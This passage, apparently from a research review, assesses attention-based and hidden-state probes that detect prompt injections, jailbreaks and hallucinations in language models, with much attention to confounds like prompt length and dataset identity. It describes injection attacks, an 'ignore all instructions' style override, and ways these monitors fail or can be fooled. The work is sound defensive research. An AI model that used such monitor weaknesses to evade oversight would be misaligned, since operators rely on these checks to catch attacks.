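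Kawasaki and Lee got the opposite result. They trained a logistic regression on the last token's hidden state, and it averaged an AUROC of 0.58 when the training and test datasets differed, well below both attention methods. They suggest that hidden states contain more details about the particular text, which a classifier can overfit. But Kawasaki and Lee used the last layer, and Zou and colleagues found that intermediate and late layers worked better than the last. Kawasaki and Lee's training sets were also much smaller and less varied. Together, the studies suggest that a hidden-state probe needs broad training data, and that attention features may be a better choice when such data is scarce.

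With current software, collecting hidden states takes less memory than collecting attention maps. For a prompt of 2,048 tokens, Kawasaki and Lee measured peak memory use of 9.6 GB for the attention methods and 2.2 GB for the hidden-state classifier. Both attention methods use only the last row of each map, so code that computed just this row could remove much of the difference.

### Successful and failed injections

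All these tests count any prompt that contains an injection as an attack, whether or not the model follows the injection. Gupta and Tembey, who work for the security company Operant AI, asked whether detectors respond differently to attacks that succeed. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models, and a language model judged every response twice and reviewed unclear cases again. It judged that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B followed 800 attacks and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it followed 569.

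They tested Attention Tracker, PIShield and three other methods. An exposure probe by Dong and colleagues reads the hidden state just before the answer and predicts whether the model has seen an injection. A role probe measures how much the hidden states of untrusted text resemble those of a system message. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic, translates hidden states into words, and a classifier then looks for words connected with attacks. Unlike the other methods, this classifier also uses tokens from the response. Gupta and Tembey adapted all the methods to one prompt format, so PIShield, for example, received the whole prompt instead of just the data. Each AUROC compares one group of attacks with the same 1,000 harmless prompts:

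| Detector | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Jacobian lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Of the five, Attention Tracker was the best on successful attacks and PIShield was the best on failed ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that PIShield measures whether an injection is present, while Attention Tracker measures how much it influences the model. A crude order to ignore all instructions is easy to recognise, which produces a strong presence signal and helps the model refuse. To follow a subtler instruction, the model has to use the injected text as it forms its answer, and attention from the last token is one way that text can influence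 the answer.

The table is only indirect evidence for this, because it never compares successful attacks with failed ones. If the scores of all three groups were normally distributed with equal variance, the AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones on Qwen would be

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(0.949)-\Phi^{-1}(0.691)\big)\approx 0.87$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemma it would be 0.81. The real distributions may look quite different, but the average scores at least point the same way. On Qwen, Attention Tracker's average attack score was 0.808 for successful attacks and 0.475 for failed ones.

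The two groups also contain different attacks, and Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length, source or type could explain the result. They also replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that worked, mostly by adding an order to treat the injected instruction as the controlling request. These replacements make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, and the added order could attract attention by itself. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, too few to explain a gap of the same size.

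The exposure probe doesn't fit a simple division between presence and influence. Like PIShield, it was trained on labels that recorded only whether an injection was present, and it also reads a hidden state near the end of the prompt. Yet it did better on successful attacks with both models. So neither the training labels nor the choice between attention and hidden states is enough to predict which attacks a detector will find.

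### Predicting whether an injection will succeed

*BASIS* (Qin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to make the missing comparison directly. It uses the same features as AttnDA, one focus score per head. One linear probe predicts whether an injection is present, and a second, trained only on attacks, predicts whether the model will follow it. The system rejects a prompt only if both predictions are positive, so users can still get an answer when the model would have ignored the injection.

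Results on detecting whether an injection is present complicate the idea that Attention Tracker measures an injection's influence. On all six models that Qin and colleagues tested, Attention Tracker and their own presence probe both reached an AUROC of 1.000. On a sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, Attention Tracker also rejected every failed attack. But in Gupta and Tembey's data, it struggled to distinguish failed attacks from harmless prompts. A likely explanation is that the attacks in Qin and colleagues' benchmark are obvious enough to shift attention whether or not they succeed.

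The second probe seems to detect influence. With one weak version of the sentiment instruction, 178 of 500 attacks succeeded. The combined system let eight of these through and rejected 12.4% of the failed attacks, whereas Attention Tracker rejected all of the failed attacks. With another weak version, 265 attacks succeeded. The combined system let 19 of these through and rejected 8.9% of the failed attacks. According to Gupta and Tembey, the success probe averaged an AUROC of 0.953 among attacks, compared with 0.707 for the presence probe's score.

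For Qwen3-8B, the presence probe used about 10 heads, mostly ones whose focus on the instruction fell. The success probe used 100 to 300 heads, with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights. Attention therefore contains information about whether an attack will work, but a simple average over a few heads whose focus fell misses much of it.

Using this information to let attacks through is risky because Qin and colleagues labelled each attack from a single response. If the deployed model samples its answers randomly, an attack that failed once may succeed on another try. An operator who also wants to know who is attacking the system still needs the presence probe.

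### Jailbreaks and the system prompt

In an ordinary jailbreak, the user writes the whole message, so there is no separate user instruction to compare with the data. *AttentionDefense* (Siska and Sankaran, 2025) instead uses the system prompt, the text an operator places before every conversation. Its detector runs a small model, Phi-2, on a fixed system prompt followed by the user's message and generates one token. For every head in the last layer, it then records how much attention this token gives to each system prompt token. A 20-token system prompt and 32 heads give 640 numbers, however long the user's message is.

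Siska and Sankaran trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on 1,400 known jailbreaks and 4,500 harmless prompts. They tested it on 269 jailbreaks collected from the internet and 577 new ones written by a system of language models. They required a precision above 0.99, which means that fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts could be harmless. The table gives the F1 scores:

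| Detector | Known jailbreaks | New jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Attention in Phi-2 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Attention in Phi-3.5-mini | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Text embeddings from OpenAI | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| GPT-4 before safety training | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4 after safety training | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With a precision of 0.99, an F1 of 0.86 means the detector caught about 76% of the jailbreaks and raised about four false alarms among the 2,000 harmless test prompts. Precision depends on how common jailbreaks are. If only one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, the same error rates would give a precision of about 28%.

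Attention did as well on new jailbreaks as on known ones, while the text embeddings did much worse. Siska and Sankaran take this as evidence that attention captures how the model responds to a jailbreak as well as what the text means. But the harmless test prompts were questions like those people type into a search engine, while jailbreaks are often whole paragraphs. The comparison doesn't include a classifier that uses only length, so we can't tell how much of the result depends on length.

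The detector's performance also depends heavily on its system prompt. Siska and Sankaran tried three warnings against harmful content and three against attempts to override instructions, alone and in combination. The system prompt that worked best on new jailbreaks only said to refuse any request to disregard instructions. Combining the longest warning of each kind gave the lowest F1 score. They chose the best wording on the same new jailbreaks they report results for, so 0.86 is probably somewhat too high.

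An operator who changes the system prompt has to rerun the model on all the training examples, because each feature is tied to a particular token of the old prompt. Detection also depends on the model. Phi-3.5-mini, which is safety-trained, refused 41% of the new jailbreaks, compared with 8% for Phi-2, but Phi-3.5-mini's attention was much less useful for detecting them. PIShield showed the opposite pattern for hidden states. It worked on instruction-tuned models, but Zou and colleagues found no layer that worked well in a version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning.

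## Can attention features detect invented answers?

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact although it is false or unsupported by the text the model was given. The best-controlled comparison of attention features comes from research on detecting hallucinations. In the 2026 paper on attention sinks, Binkowski and colleagues computed six kinds of features from the same attention maps, trained the same logistic regression on each kind, and tested them on the same answers, so differences between the scores should mostly reflect how each feature summarises the maps. Studies of prompt injection, by contrast, usually compare detectors that differ in several ways at once, such as their heads, training data and thresholds.

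### Lookback ratios

One of the six is the lookback ratio from 2024, which compares attention to the source text with attention to the answer so far. Chuang and colleagues designed it for cases where the source text contains the right facts but the model adds details that aren't in it. They had Llama-2-7B-Chat summarise 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions about supplied passages. GPT-4o then marked unsupported parts in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers.

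They trained one logistic regression on the lookback ratios of all 1,024 heads and others on hidden states from single layers. They tested the probes on passages whose boundaries GPT-4o had marked and on eight-token windows, which are closer to what a live monitor would have to classify. Each cell gives the AUROC for a probe trained on question answering, then for one trained on summaries:

| Test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states, layer 28 |
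|---|---|---|
| Marked passages, same task | 0.91, 0.89 | 0.91, 0.83 |
| Marked passages, other task | 0.85, 0.82 | 0.84, 0.85 |
| Windows, same task | 0.87, 0.85 | 0.97, 0.95 |
| Windows, other task | 0.66, 0.66 | 0.58, 0.59 |

Chuang and colleagues' conclusion that lookback ratios transfer better between tasks holds for windows, although the better transfer score there is only 0.66. On marked passages, the two kinds of probe are about equal.

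The hidden-state scores of 0.97 and 0.95 are suspiciously high. Windows should be harder to classify than marked passages, because a window can mix supported and unsupported text. The scores may be this high because overlapping windows from the same answer ended up in both the training and the test data.

The original hypothesis, that unsupported details go with less attention to the source, holds for only some attention heads. For others, the probe learned negative weights, so more attention to the source counted as evidence of an error. When a probe trained on question answering was tested on summaries, the 100 heads with the largest weights of either sign gave an AUROC of 0.83. The 100 most positive heads gave only 0.75, and the 100 most negative gave 0.74. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the negative heads help keep an answer consistent with itself. Some of the negative weights may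 instead cancel variation that several heads share.

They also used the probe to guide the model's writing. At each step, the model drafted eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the system kept the one with the best probe score. On a new set of news articles, this raised the share of summaries that GPT-4o judged correct from 49.0% to 58.6%. Hidden-state probes gave no improvement. An existing text classifier, trained on about 731,000 examples, did as well as the lookback probe, at 59.0%, without using attention. Choosing between drafts doesn't change any attention weights, so this experiment doesn't test whether low attention to the source causes errors.

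### Transfer to other models

Chuang and colleagues also tested their 7B probe on the 13B version of Llama 2, using their regression to convert the larger model's ratios into estimates of the smaller model's. On marked passages from question answering, the transferred probe reached an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.93 for a probe trained on the 13B model. On windows, the transferred probe scored 0.62 and the 13B probe 0.64, both only modestly above the chance level of 0.5.

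Bar-Shalom and colleagues ran a harder test in 2026 with six models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They trained each detector on five models and tested it on the sixth, using each model as the test model in turn. Lookback ratios had an average AUROC of 0.515, close to guessing. Matching heads with similar behaviour before training raised this to 0.571, still below the 0.598 from the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

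Their own network, which ignores the order of heads and also uses token probabilities, averaged 0.678 in one version and 0.694 in another. With only attention, the two versions scored 0.646 and 0.656, and with only token probabilities the network scored 0.645. Adding attention to the probabilities therefore improves the score by three to five points. On two new datasets with answers from other models, the network averaged 0.67–0.68, compared with 0.54 for the probability baseline. Different models apparently share some attention signal, but it is much weaker than the signal a probe can find in the model it was trained on.

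### Laplacian eigenvalues

Binkowski and colleagues (2025) tested how well the Laplacian eigenvalues predict wrong answers on six question-answering datasets and three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Phi-3.5). On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, the AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.889 with the Laplacian eigenvalues, 0.843 with the eigenvalues of the attention maps themselves, and 0.842 with log-determinants. The Laplacian eigenvalues ranked first in 14 of the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

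The two weaker features depend only on each token's attention to itself. The Laplacian eigenvalues also include the average attention each token receives, and this addition probably causes the improvement of almost five points.

Using all layers worked much better than using one. With answers generated at a low temperature, which makes word choice less random, the Laplacian probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.872 on TriviaQA with all layers and 0.780 with the best single layer. Both versions had at most 512 inputs after principal component analysis, so the larger number of raw features can't be the whole explanation. The best single layer also changed with the dataset. For this model, it was layer 14 on one and layer 31 on another, counting from 0.

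Binkowski and colleagues then trained the probe on one dataset and tested it on another. With Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on TriviaQA got these AUROCs:

| Test dataset | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on the test dataset's own training split |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.818 | 0.827 |
| SQuAD v2 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| HaluEval | 0.813 | 0.873 |
| CoQA | 0.702 | 0.830 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.522 | 0.829 |

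The probe's score barely dropped on NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. On TruthfulQA it was little better than guessing, and a probe trained on TruthfulQA scored only 0.631 on TriviaQA. Binkowski and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA is small, with 817 questions, and unbalanced. Its questions also differ from those in the other two sets because they target common misconceptions. A model that repeats a popular myth is reproducing something common in its training data, so its attention features may look more like those of a correct answer than an invented one.

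### Six summaries of the same maps

The 2026 paper by Binkowski and colleagues added lookback ratios, which were missing from the 2025 comparison, as well as sink scores and the spanning-tree score of Bazarova and colleagues. It covers four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters and seven datasets, two of which consist of maths problems, for a total of 28 model-dataset pairs. For each pair, the researchers split the answers into five folds, trained a probe on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this so that each fold was tested once. They used the same folds for every feature.

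The table shows results for Mistral-Nemo, the largest of the four models. Each cell gives the mean AUROC and its standard deviation across folds. GSM8K is a set of school maths problems.

| Feature | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-determinants | 0.810 ± 0.013 | 0.750 ± 0.019 | 0.798 ± 0.048 | 0.797 ± 0.063 |
| Eigenvalues of the map | 0.815 ± 0.014 | 0.730 ± 0.026 | 0.779 ± 0.056 | 0.780 ± 0.062 |
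| Laplacian eigenvalues | 0.860 ± 0.003 | 0.765 ± 0.028 | 0.806 ± 0.042 | 0.804 ± 0.049 |
| Lookback ratios | 0.866 ± 0.009 | 0.782 ± 0.022 | 0.804 ± 0.039 | 0.841 ± 0.063 |
| Spanning tree | 0.865 ± 0.007 | 0.776 ± 0.025 | 0.811 ± 0.030 | 0.813 ± 0.062 |
| Sink scores | 0.878 ± 0.008 | 0.787 ± 0.026 | 0.821 ± 0.052 | 0.811 ± 0.036 |

Sink scores were the best feature in 23 of the 28 pairs. They typically led the second-best feature by about 0.01, and in most cases the lead was smaller than the standard deviation across folds. Some gaps were larger. On a second set of maths problems, sink scores led by 0.041 with Llama-3.1-8B, but with Llama-3.2-3B they scored lower than log-determinants (0.757 against 0.809).

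A lead smaller than the standard deviation can still be real, because a fold with unusually hard answers lowers the scores of all the features and may hardly change the gaps between them. Measuring how much the gap varies from fold to fold would be a better test. Winning 23 pairs is also more convincing than any single lead, although pairs that share a model or a dataset aren't independent.

But the comparison also slightly favors sink scores. Binkowski and colleagues tried nine values of k, the number of sink scores kept for each head, and reported the best result for each pair. They did the same for both kinds of eigenvalues, but lookback ratios and the spanning tree have no such setting. If nine versions of a feature all had a true AUROC of 0.800, and their measured scores had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.005, the best of the nine would score about 0.807 on average.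 The errors here are surely correlated, since the versions share most of their data, so the real gain is smaller, but it could still account for part of a 0.01 lead.

The older lookback ratio did surprisingly well, beating the Laplacian eigenvalues in 17 pairs, losing in 10 and tying in 1. Most tasks had no source document, so for these the ratio compared attention to the prompt with attention to the answer. It apparently measures something more general than whether a model is sticking to a document.

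Training on labels mattered more than the choice among the better features. The original LLM-Check score averages log-determinants without training. A logistic regression on the same log-determinants beat it in all 28 pairs, by 0.04 to 0.15. Mitsuzawa and Garreau used the Laplacian eigenvalues without training a probe, and their AUROCs on three small models ranged from 0.47 to 0.74.

Even the best results leave many errors undetected. If the probe's scores for right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance, then at an AUROC of 0.878, a cut-off that flags 5% of the right answers catches about half of the wrong ones, and a cut-off that flags 1% catches about a quarter.

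### What the sink-score probe picks up

To see which sink scores mattered, Binkowski and colleagues trained a second probe with an L1 penalty. It kept only 1–4% of the features. For Llama-3.2-3B, it kept 38 of 6,720 on GSM8K and 204 on NQ-Open. The middle and final layers had the largest total weight.

A few dozen features are therefore enough for a good score, but the others may contain the same information. The percentage also depends on the amount of data. With a fixed penalty setting, a larger dataset usually lets the probe keep more features, and NQ-Open had about twice as many answers as GSM8K. For lookback ratios, Chuang and colleagues instead described the signal as spread out, because keeping only the ten heads with the largest weights reduced the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.71 when they moved from question answering to summaries.

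The tokens with the highest sink scores were mostly start markers, spaces, punctuation and answer-format markers. A large attention weight on such a token may have little effect on the head's output, because the value vectors of sinks are often small. Binkowski and colleagues argue that the probe relies mainly on sinks with large value vectors, which do affect the output.

The evidence comes from comparing the layers of Llama-3.2-3B. On two datasets, the middle layers with the largest probe weights also had the largest difference in attention output size between wrong and right answers. Other layers didn't fit this pattern. The output's size also depends on the attention weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the value vectors. The paper calls sink scores "a correlational signal" and proposes disabling heads to test whether sinks contribute to hallucinations.

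### Missing knowledge and ignored text

The best way to pool attention may depend on the kind of hallucination. Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez (2025), in *The Map of Misbelief*, distinguish two. An extrinsic hallucination occurs when the model lacks a fact, or can't retrieve it, and makes something up. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the supplied text or adds to it. If a passage gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, the answer is true but still counts as an intrinsic hallucination.

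Hajji and colleagues built on RAUQ, a method that needs no trained probe. It gives each new token a confidence that combines the token's own probability with the confidence of the token before it:

$$c_t=\gamma\,p_t+(1-\gamma)\,a_t\,c_{t-1}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability of token t, $a_t$ is an attention weight and γ is a constant between 0 and 1. In the original method, $a_t$ is the attention to the previous token in one selected head per layer. With γ = 0.5, a token probability of 0.9 and a previous confidence of 0.8, the new confidence $c_t$ is 0.69 if $a_t$ is 0.6 and 0.49 if $a_t$ is 0.1. The method averages $-\log c_t$ over the answer's tokens in each layer and uses the highest average as the answer's uncertainty.

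They replaced $a_t$ with the average attention to either all earlier tokens or only the input tokens, and tested both on six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Averaging over only the input tokens worked better for intrinsic hallucinations. Semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ, worked well for extrinsic hallucinations but generally failed on intrinsic ones. This would make sense if a model's invented answers vary between samples when it lacks a fact, but its answer stays the same when it ignores a passage.

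The result is weaker evidence about attention than it seems. The attention weights in a row sum to 1, so their average over m input tokens is at most 1/m. For a 200-token passage, this average, $a_t$, is at most 0.005, so the attention term is very small unless the token was very improbable. If the experiments followed the published formula, the score for long inputs was close to an average of log-probabilities. Using the total attention to the input instead of the average would avoid this.

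### Who decides that an answer is wrong

Nearly all the labels in these studies come from other language models. GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages for Chuang and colleagues. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in the 2025 study by Binkowski and colleagues, and GPT-4.1 did so in their 2026 study, except on GSM8K, where a program checked the result. Hajji and colleagues mostly used AlignScore, an automatic measure of whether a text agrees with its source.

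Human checks of the labels were small. Chuang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with human judgments on 70 summaries and found 97% agreement. With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 90% to 99%. The 2026 paper reports a manual inspection of a random subset but no agreement rate. Random labelling errors would lower all the scores, but systematic errors could raise them. For example, if a judge tends to mark long or hesitant answers as wrong, a probe can score well by detecting length or hesitation.

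The labels also cover more than invented answers. In the question-answering studies, any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, including a slip in arithmetic or a common misconception. The researchers removed refusals, along with other answers that the judge couldn't verify. For HaluEval, the 2026 study removed 2,468 of Llama-3.1-8B's 10,000 answers but only 34 of Mistral-Nemo's, so the scores for these two models come from different sets of questions. A monitor in real use would also have to handle the kinds of answers that the test left out.

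The two studies by Binkowski and colleagues used only models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. The scores don't rise or fall steadily with size in this range, so they are a poor guide to much larger models. Better models also make fewer errors to learn from. On TriviaQA, 47% of the answers from the two smallest models in the 2026 study were wrong, compared with about a third from the two largest. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, researchers would need to label about 20,000 answers to collect 1,000 errors.

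## Is the probe reading the model or only the prompt?

Once a model's weights are fixed, the text determines its attention maps, so in a sense every probe on attention maps reads the text. The probe's score matters less if a simple property of the text, such as its length, vocabulary or source, predicts the label just as well. Such a property is a confound if it differs between the classes and lets the probe succeed without detecting the property of interest. A high score is then weak evidence about how the model works.

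### Prompt length

Suppose an attention head puts 60% of its attention on the prompt and 40% on the answer so far, whatever the prompt is. Its average weight per prompt token is 0.6/100 = 0.006 for a 100-token prompt and 0.6/330 = 0.0018 for a 330-token prompt. A threshold of 0.003 separates the two prompts, even though the head splits its attention the same way for both.

The poems in the study by Sorokoletova and colleagues were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose, so length alone might be enough to tell the formats apart. How well it would work depends on how much length varies within each format. If the logarithm of length follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.4 in both formats, about two thirds of the prompts in a format are within a factor of 1.5 of its median. The AUROC for length alone is then

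$$\Phi\left(\frac{\ln 3.3}{0.4\sqrt{2}}\right)\approx 0.98$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.3 it is 0.998, about the same as the attention probe's 0.997.

This is arithmetic, not an experimental result. The poetry paper has no length-only baseline, meaning a classifier given only the number of tokens. It would take minutes to run and would show how much of the format result requires attention maps. Length could also contribute to the weak safety scores if, for example, longer poems get unsafe answers more often.

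Taking the maximum over heads weakens the link between prompt length and the features. In the example, one head's weights on the prompt add up to 0.6. With 40 such heads, the maxima add up to 0.6 if all heads have the same map, but to 24 if each head puts its full 0.6 on a different token. The average maximum per token can therefore range from 0.006 to 0.24 for the short prompt and from 0.0018 to 0.073 for the long one. These ranges overlap, so a difference in length no longer guarantees a difference in the features, though it probably still produces one unless the heads spread out over many more tokens in longer prompts.

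The probe's coefficients partly fit this explanation. Shorter prompts have higher averages, which would explain why attention to punctuation and function words predicted prose. The many line breaks in poems should make the effect especially strong for punctuation, which had the largest coefficients. If all the punctuation together gets 20% of the attention, the average is 0.02 per mark in a prose request with 10 marks and 0.004 in a poem with 50. This fivefold difference is larger than the difference in length. But length can't explain why attention to figurative language predicted verse.

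Multiplying each feature by the number of prompt tokens partly corrects for prompt length. In the example, this gives 0.006 × 100 = 0.6 and 0.0018 × 330 ≈ 0.6, so the difference disappears. In real heads, some information about length would remain because attention doesn't fall in exact proportion to length. One reason is that an attention sink may keep most of its share in a long prompt.

Length-matched pairs are a better control. DeepSeek-R1 could rewrite each request as prose of the same length as the poem, with otherwise similar instructions. This would also give both formats the same author. If the probe still separated the formats, neither length nor authorship would be the reason.

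### Role labels

The 72 features also depend on role labels that come from outside Qwen3-14B. When a prompt has no figurative words, its 12 figurative features have nothing to average, and the paper doesn't specify what value they get. If they are set to zero, the zeros show that the annotators found nothing figurative, which strongly suggests that the prompt is prose.

Softmax attention weights are always positive, so a filled-in zero differs from any real average. A linear probe can exploit this by assigning positive weights to the figurative features. Its predictions would then partly reproduce the annotators' judgement of the text, and its success would not be evidence about how Qwen3-14B processes verse. Filling the gaps with the average of the other prompts would make this leak much harder for a linear probe to exploit.

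The same problem could affect scene-setting, the role for text that is neither figurative nor part of the harmful request. A poem that is one long metaphor may have no such text. Empty roles could therefore explain why attention to figurative language predicted verse and attention to scene-setting predicted prose, but so could real differences in attention.

One way to measure both artefacts is to replace every attention weight with 1 divided by the number of visible tokens and keep the role labels. The features then contain only length and which roles are present. If a probe trained on them also reached an AUROC of 0.997, the format result could be reproduced without any information from Qwen3-14B. If it scored much lower, the difference would come from the real attention maps.

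### The same problem in hidden-state probes

Probes on hidden states can also succeed by detecting length, even though the entries of a hidden state don't have to sum to 1. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) used probes to detect prompt injections from the hidden states of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads text and images. They added an injection to one step of each of 80 recorded web-browsing tasks, either as a banner on the screenshot, as text in the page's structure, or as text in a tool's output. The probes used 107,520 numbers per step, and the test set had 20 tasks.

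The AUROC was 0.998 for banners, 0.705 for page text and 0.771 for tool output. Li and colleagues then trained a logistic regression on four numbers: the step's position, the total number of steps, the prompt length, and the change in length from the clean version of the same step. It reached an AUROC of 1.000 on both kinds of text injection.

The test's design guarantees the perfect score, because the change in length is zero for every clean step and positive for every step with injected text. A real monitor has no clean copy for comparison, so this baseline is not a practical detector. But it shows that a detector can score perfectly on this test without understanding the injected text.

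The baseline can't show what the hidden-state probes used, especially as the probes scored much lower. In a more direct test, Li and colleagues used the same probes to distinguish injected text from harmless text of roughly the same length. The AUROC was 0.355 for page text and 0.362 for tool output, so the probes usually ranked the harmless text as more suspicious. They seem to have learned to detect added text rather than malicious text.

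Banners add almost no tokens, so length can't explain the 0.998. For these, Li and colleagues kept the position, font and colour of each banner and changed only what was on it. The table shows how well the original probe separated each kind of banner from clean steps, and how well it separated the malicious banners from each alternative:

| Banner | AUROC against clean steps | Malicious banners against this one |
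|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Scrambled characters | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe reacted to gibberish as strongly as to an attack, so it mostly detected the presence of text on a banner. It may also have responded to meaning, given the 0.718 for harmless instructions, but there were only five such instructions. With 20 test tasks, the 95% interval for the 0.489 is 0.327 to 0.647, so a modest real difference is also possible.

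This design would work for attention features too. Attention Tracker's failure on AgentDojo may be partly due to length. To test this, researchers could replace each injection with an equally long harmless sentence, an equally long harmless command and scrambled text. Gupta and Tembey gave attacks and harmless prompts the same template, which removes differences in layout but not in length or wording.

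### Text-only baselines

Another useful baseline is a classifier that uses only the words of the prompt, without running the model. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared hidden-state probes with naive Bayes, which counts words and short word sequences and works out which class makes those counts more likely. For each combination, they paired one dataset of harmful requests with one of harmless requests and held out 20% for testing. The probes were more than 98% accurate. Naive Bayes scored 84–100%, and over 95% on most combinations.

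The two methods could reach similar accuracy by using different information. To test this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request but keep its grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Across three models, the probes recognised only 8–37% of these requests as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests to change their sentence patterns, the probes classified 83–100% of them correctly.

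This is good evidence that the probes relied heavily on sentence patterns, but the hidden states may still contain information about harm. The training data contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, so training didn't require the probes to tell the two apart. Adding such requests to the training data would show whether a linear probe can learn to do so.

Text monitors can be better than probes even when the label describes the model's own answer. Guan, Chen and Pan (2026), in *When Do Model Internals Help?*, tested both on answers written by Qwen2.5-32B. The best hidden-state probe reached an AUROC of 0.982 for harmful answers. A small language model they trained to classify the text reached 0.995, and Qwen3Guard, an existing text monitor, reached 0.996.

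The probe takes much less compute to run, because it reuses hidden states that the model computes anyway. It can also catch harmful answers while the model is still writing them. With a rolling average over tokens, a probe caught 91% of them and raised false alarms on 1.7% of safe answers. The paper's own text classifier caught 58% with false alarms on 16%, while Qwen3Guard caught 95% with false alarms on 6%. So hidden-state probes have practical advantages, but these results don't show that hidden states contain safety information missing from the text.

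The fair baseline for a probe that predicts the outcome before the model answers is a text classifier trained on the same prompts and outcome labels. A text monitor that reads the whole answer has an advantage over the probe, because the harm is in the answer. The classifier can learn which wordings tend to get past this model, but it has no access to how the model processes a new prompt. If attention features improve on its predictions for new prompts, they add information that this classifier couldn't get from the text.

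### Control tasks

A probe can also score well because it has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept this tag wherever it appeared. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising individual words. They defined

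$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe was 97.2% accurate on real tags and 71.2% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity, the difference between the two, was 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer was 97.3% accurate on real tags but also 92.8% accurate on random ones, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The network's extra 0.1 points on the real task could easily come from its greater ability to memorise. Hewitt and Liang also found that probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective.

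Later work criticised the design of the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a real word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, while its random tag never changes. The paper argues that the control task is therefore unlike real language, because the best strategy for it is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% on random tags. That result would make it the least selective of the probes compared, but other experiments in the paper pointed to the opposite conclusion.

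When this control is applied to whole prompts, the random labels need to be tied to a property that recurs across prompts, as words do. If every prompt got its own random label, the training data would not help with a new prompt, and any probe would score about 50% on held-out prompts. In the poetry study, each of the 12 hazard categories could get one random label, shared by all its prompts. A probe that predicted these labels well on new prompts would be able to recognise topics, and topic might then explain part of its safety score.

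As a simpler check on the banner data, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The probe fitted the shuffled training labels perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but scored only 0.492 on the real test labels. A probe with 107,520 inputs can evidently memorise a small training set, but memorising noise doesn't produce a high test score.

Neither check can detect a confound such as length. A format probe that used only length would have high selectivity, because it would do very well on the real labels and fail on random ones, which have nothing to do with length. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore goes too far when it takes high selectivity as a sign that the model genuinely represents the property.

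### Unseen groups and datasets

How researchers split the data determines which shortcuts a test can expose. Grouped folds keep related examples together, such as the prose and verse versions of a request, so a probe can't train on near-copies of its test examples. But in the poetry study, a probe can still use length as a shortcut, because every fold contains short prose and long poems.

A stricter test leaves out a whole dataset. Fomin (*When Benchmarks Lie*, 2026) collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless text, and merged two closely related datasets for testing. He trained a linear probe on the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B using all the datasets but one, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset. The AUROC was 0.912, compared with 0.996 for a random split of the prompts. For the three other models in his main comparison, AUROC fell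 by 8.0 to 16.5 points.

Random splits are easy here because six of the datasets are entirely malicious and five are entirely harmless. A classifier given only each prompt's source dataset could use the share of malicious prompts in that dataset as its score. Based on the dataset sizes Fomin reports, its AUROC would be about 0.97. Predicting the more common label in each dataset would give about 90% accuracy.

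A linear classifier identified the source dataset of 89% of prompts from the same hidden states, so a probe could use dataset identity to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. On jayavibhav, a dataset with equal numbers of each, accuracy was 94.5% when the training data included other prompts from the dataset and 69.1% when it didn't. Knowing the source doesn't help separate the two classes within a balanced dataset, so the probe must also have learned other patterns that don't carry over from one dataset to another.

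To look for shortcuts, Fomin converted the hidden states with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses them as a long list of mostly zero features that are meant to be easier to interpret. He then measured how much of its weight each feature keeps when a dataset is missing from training:

$$r_j=\min_i\frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

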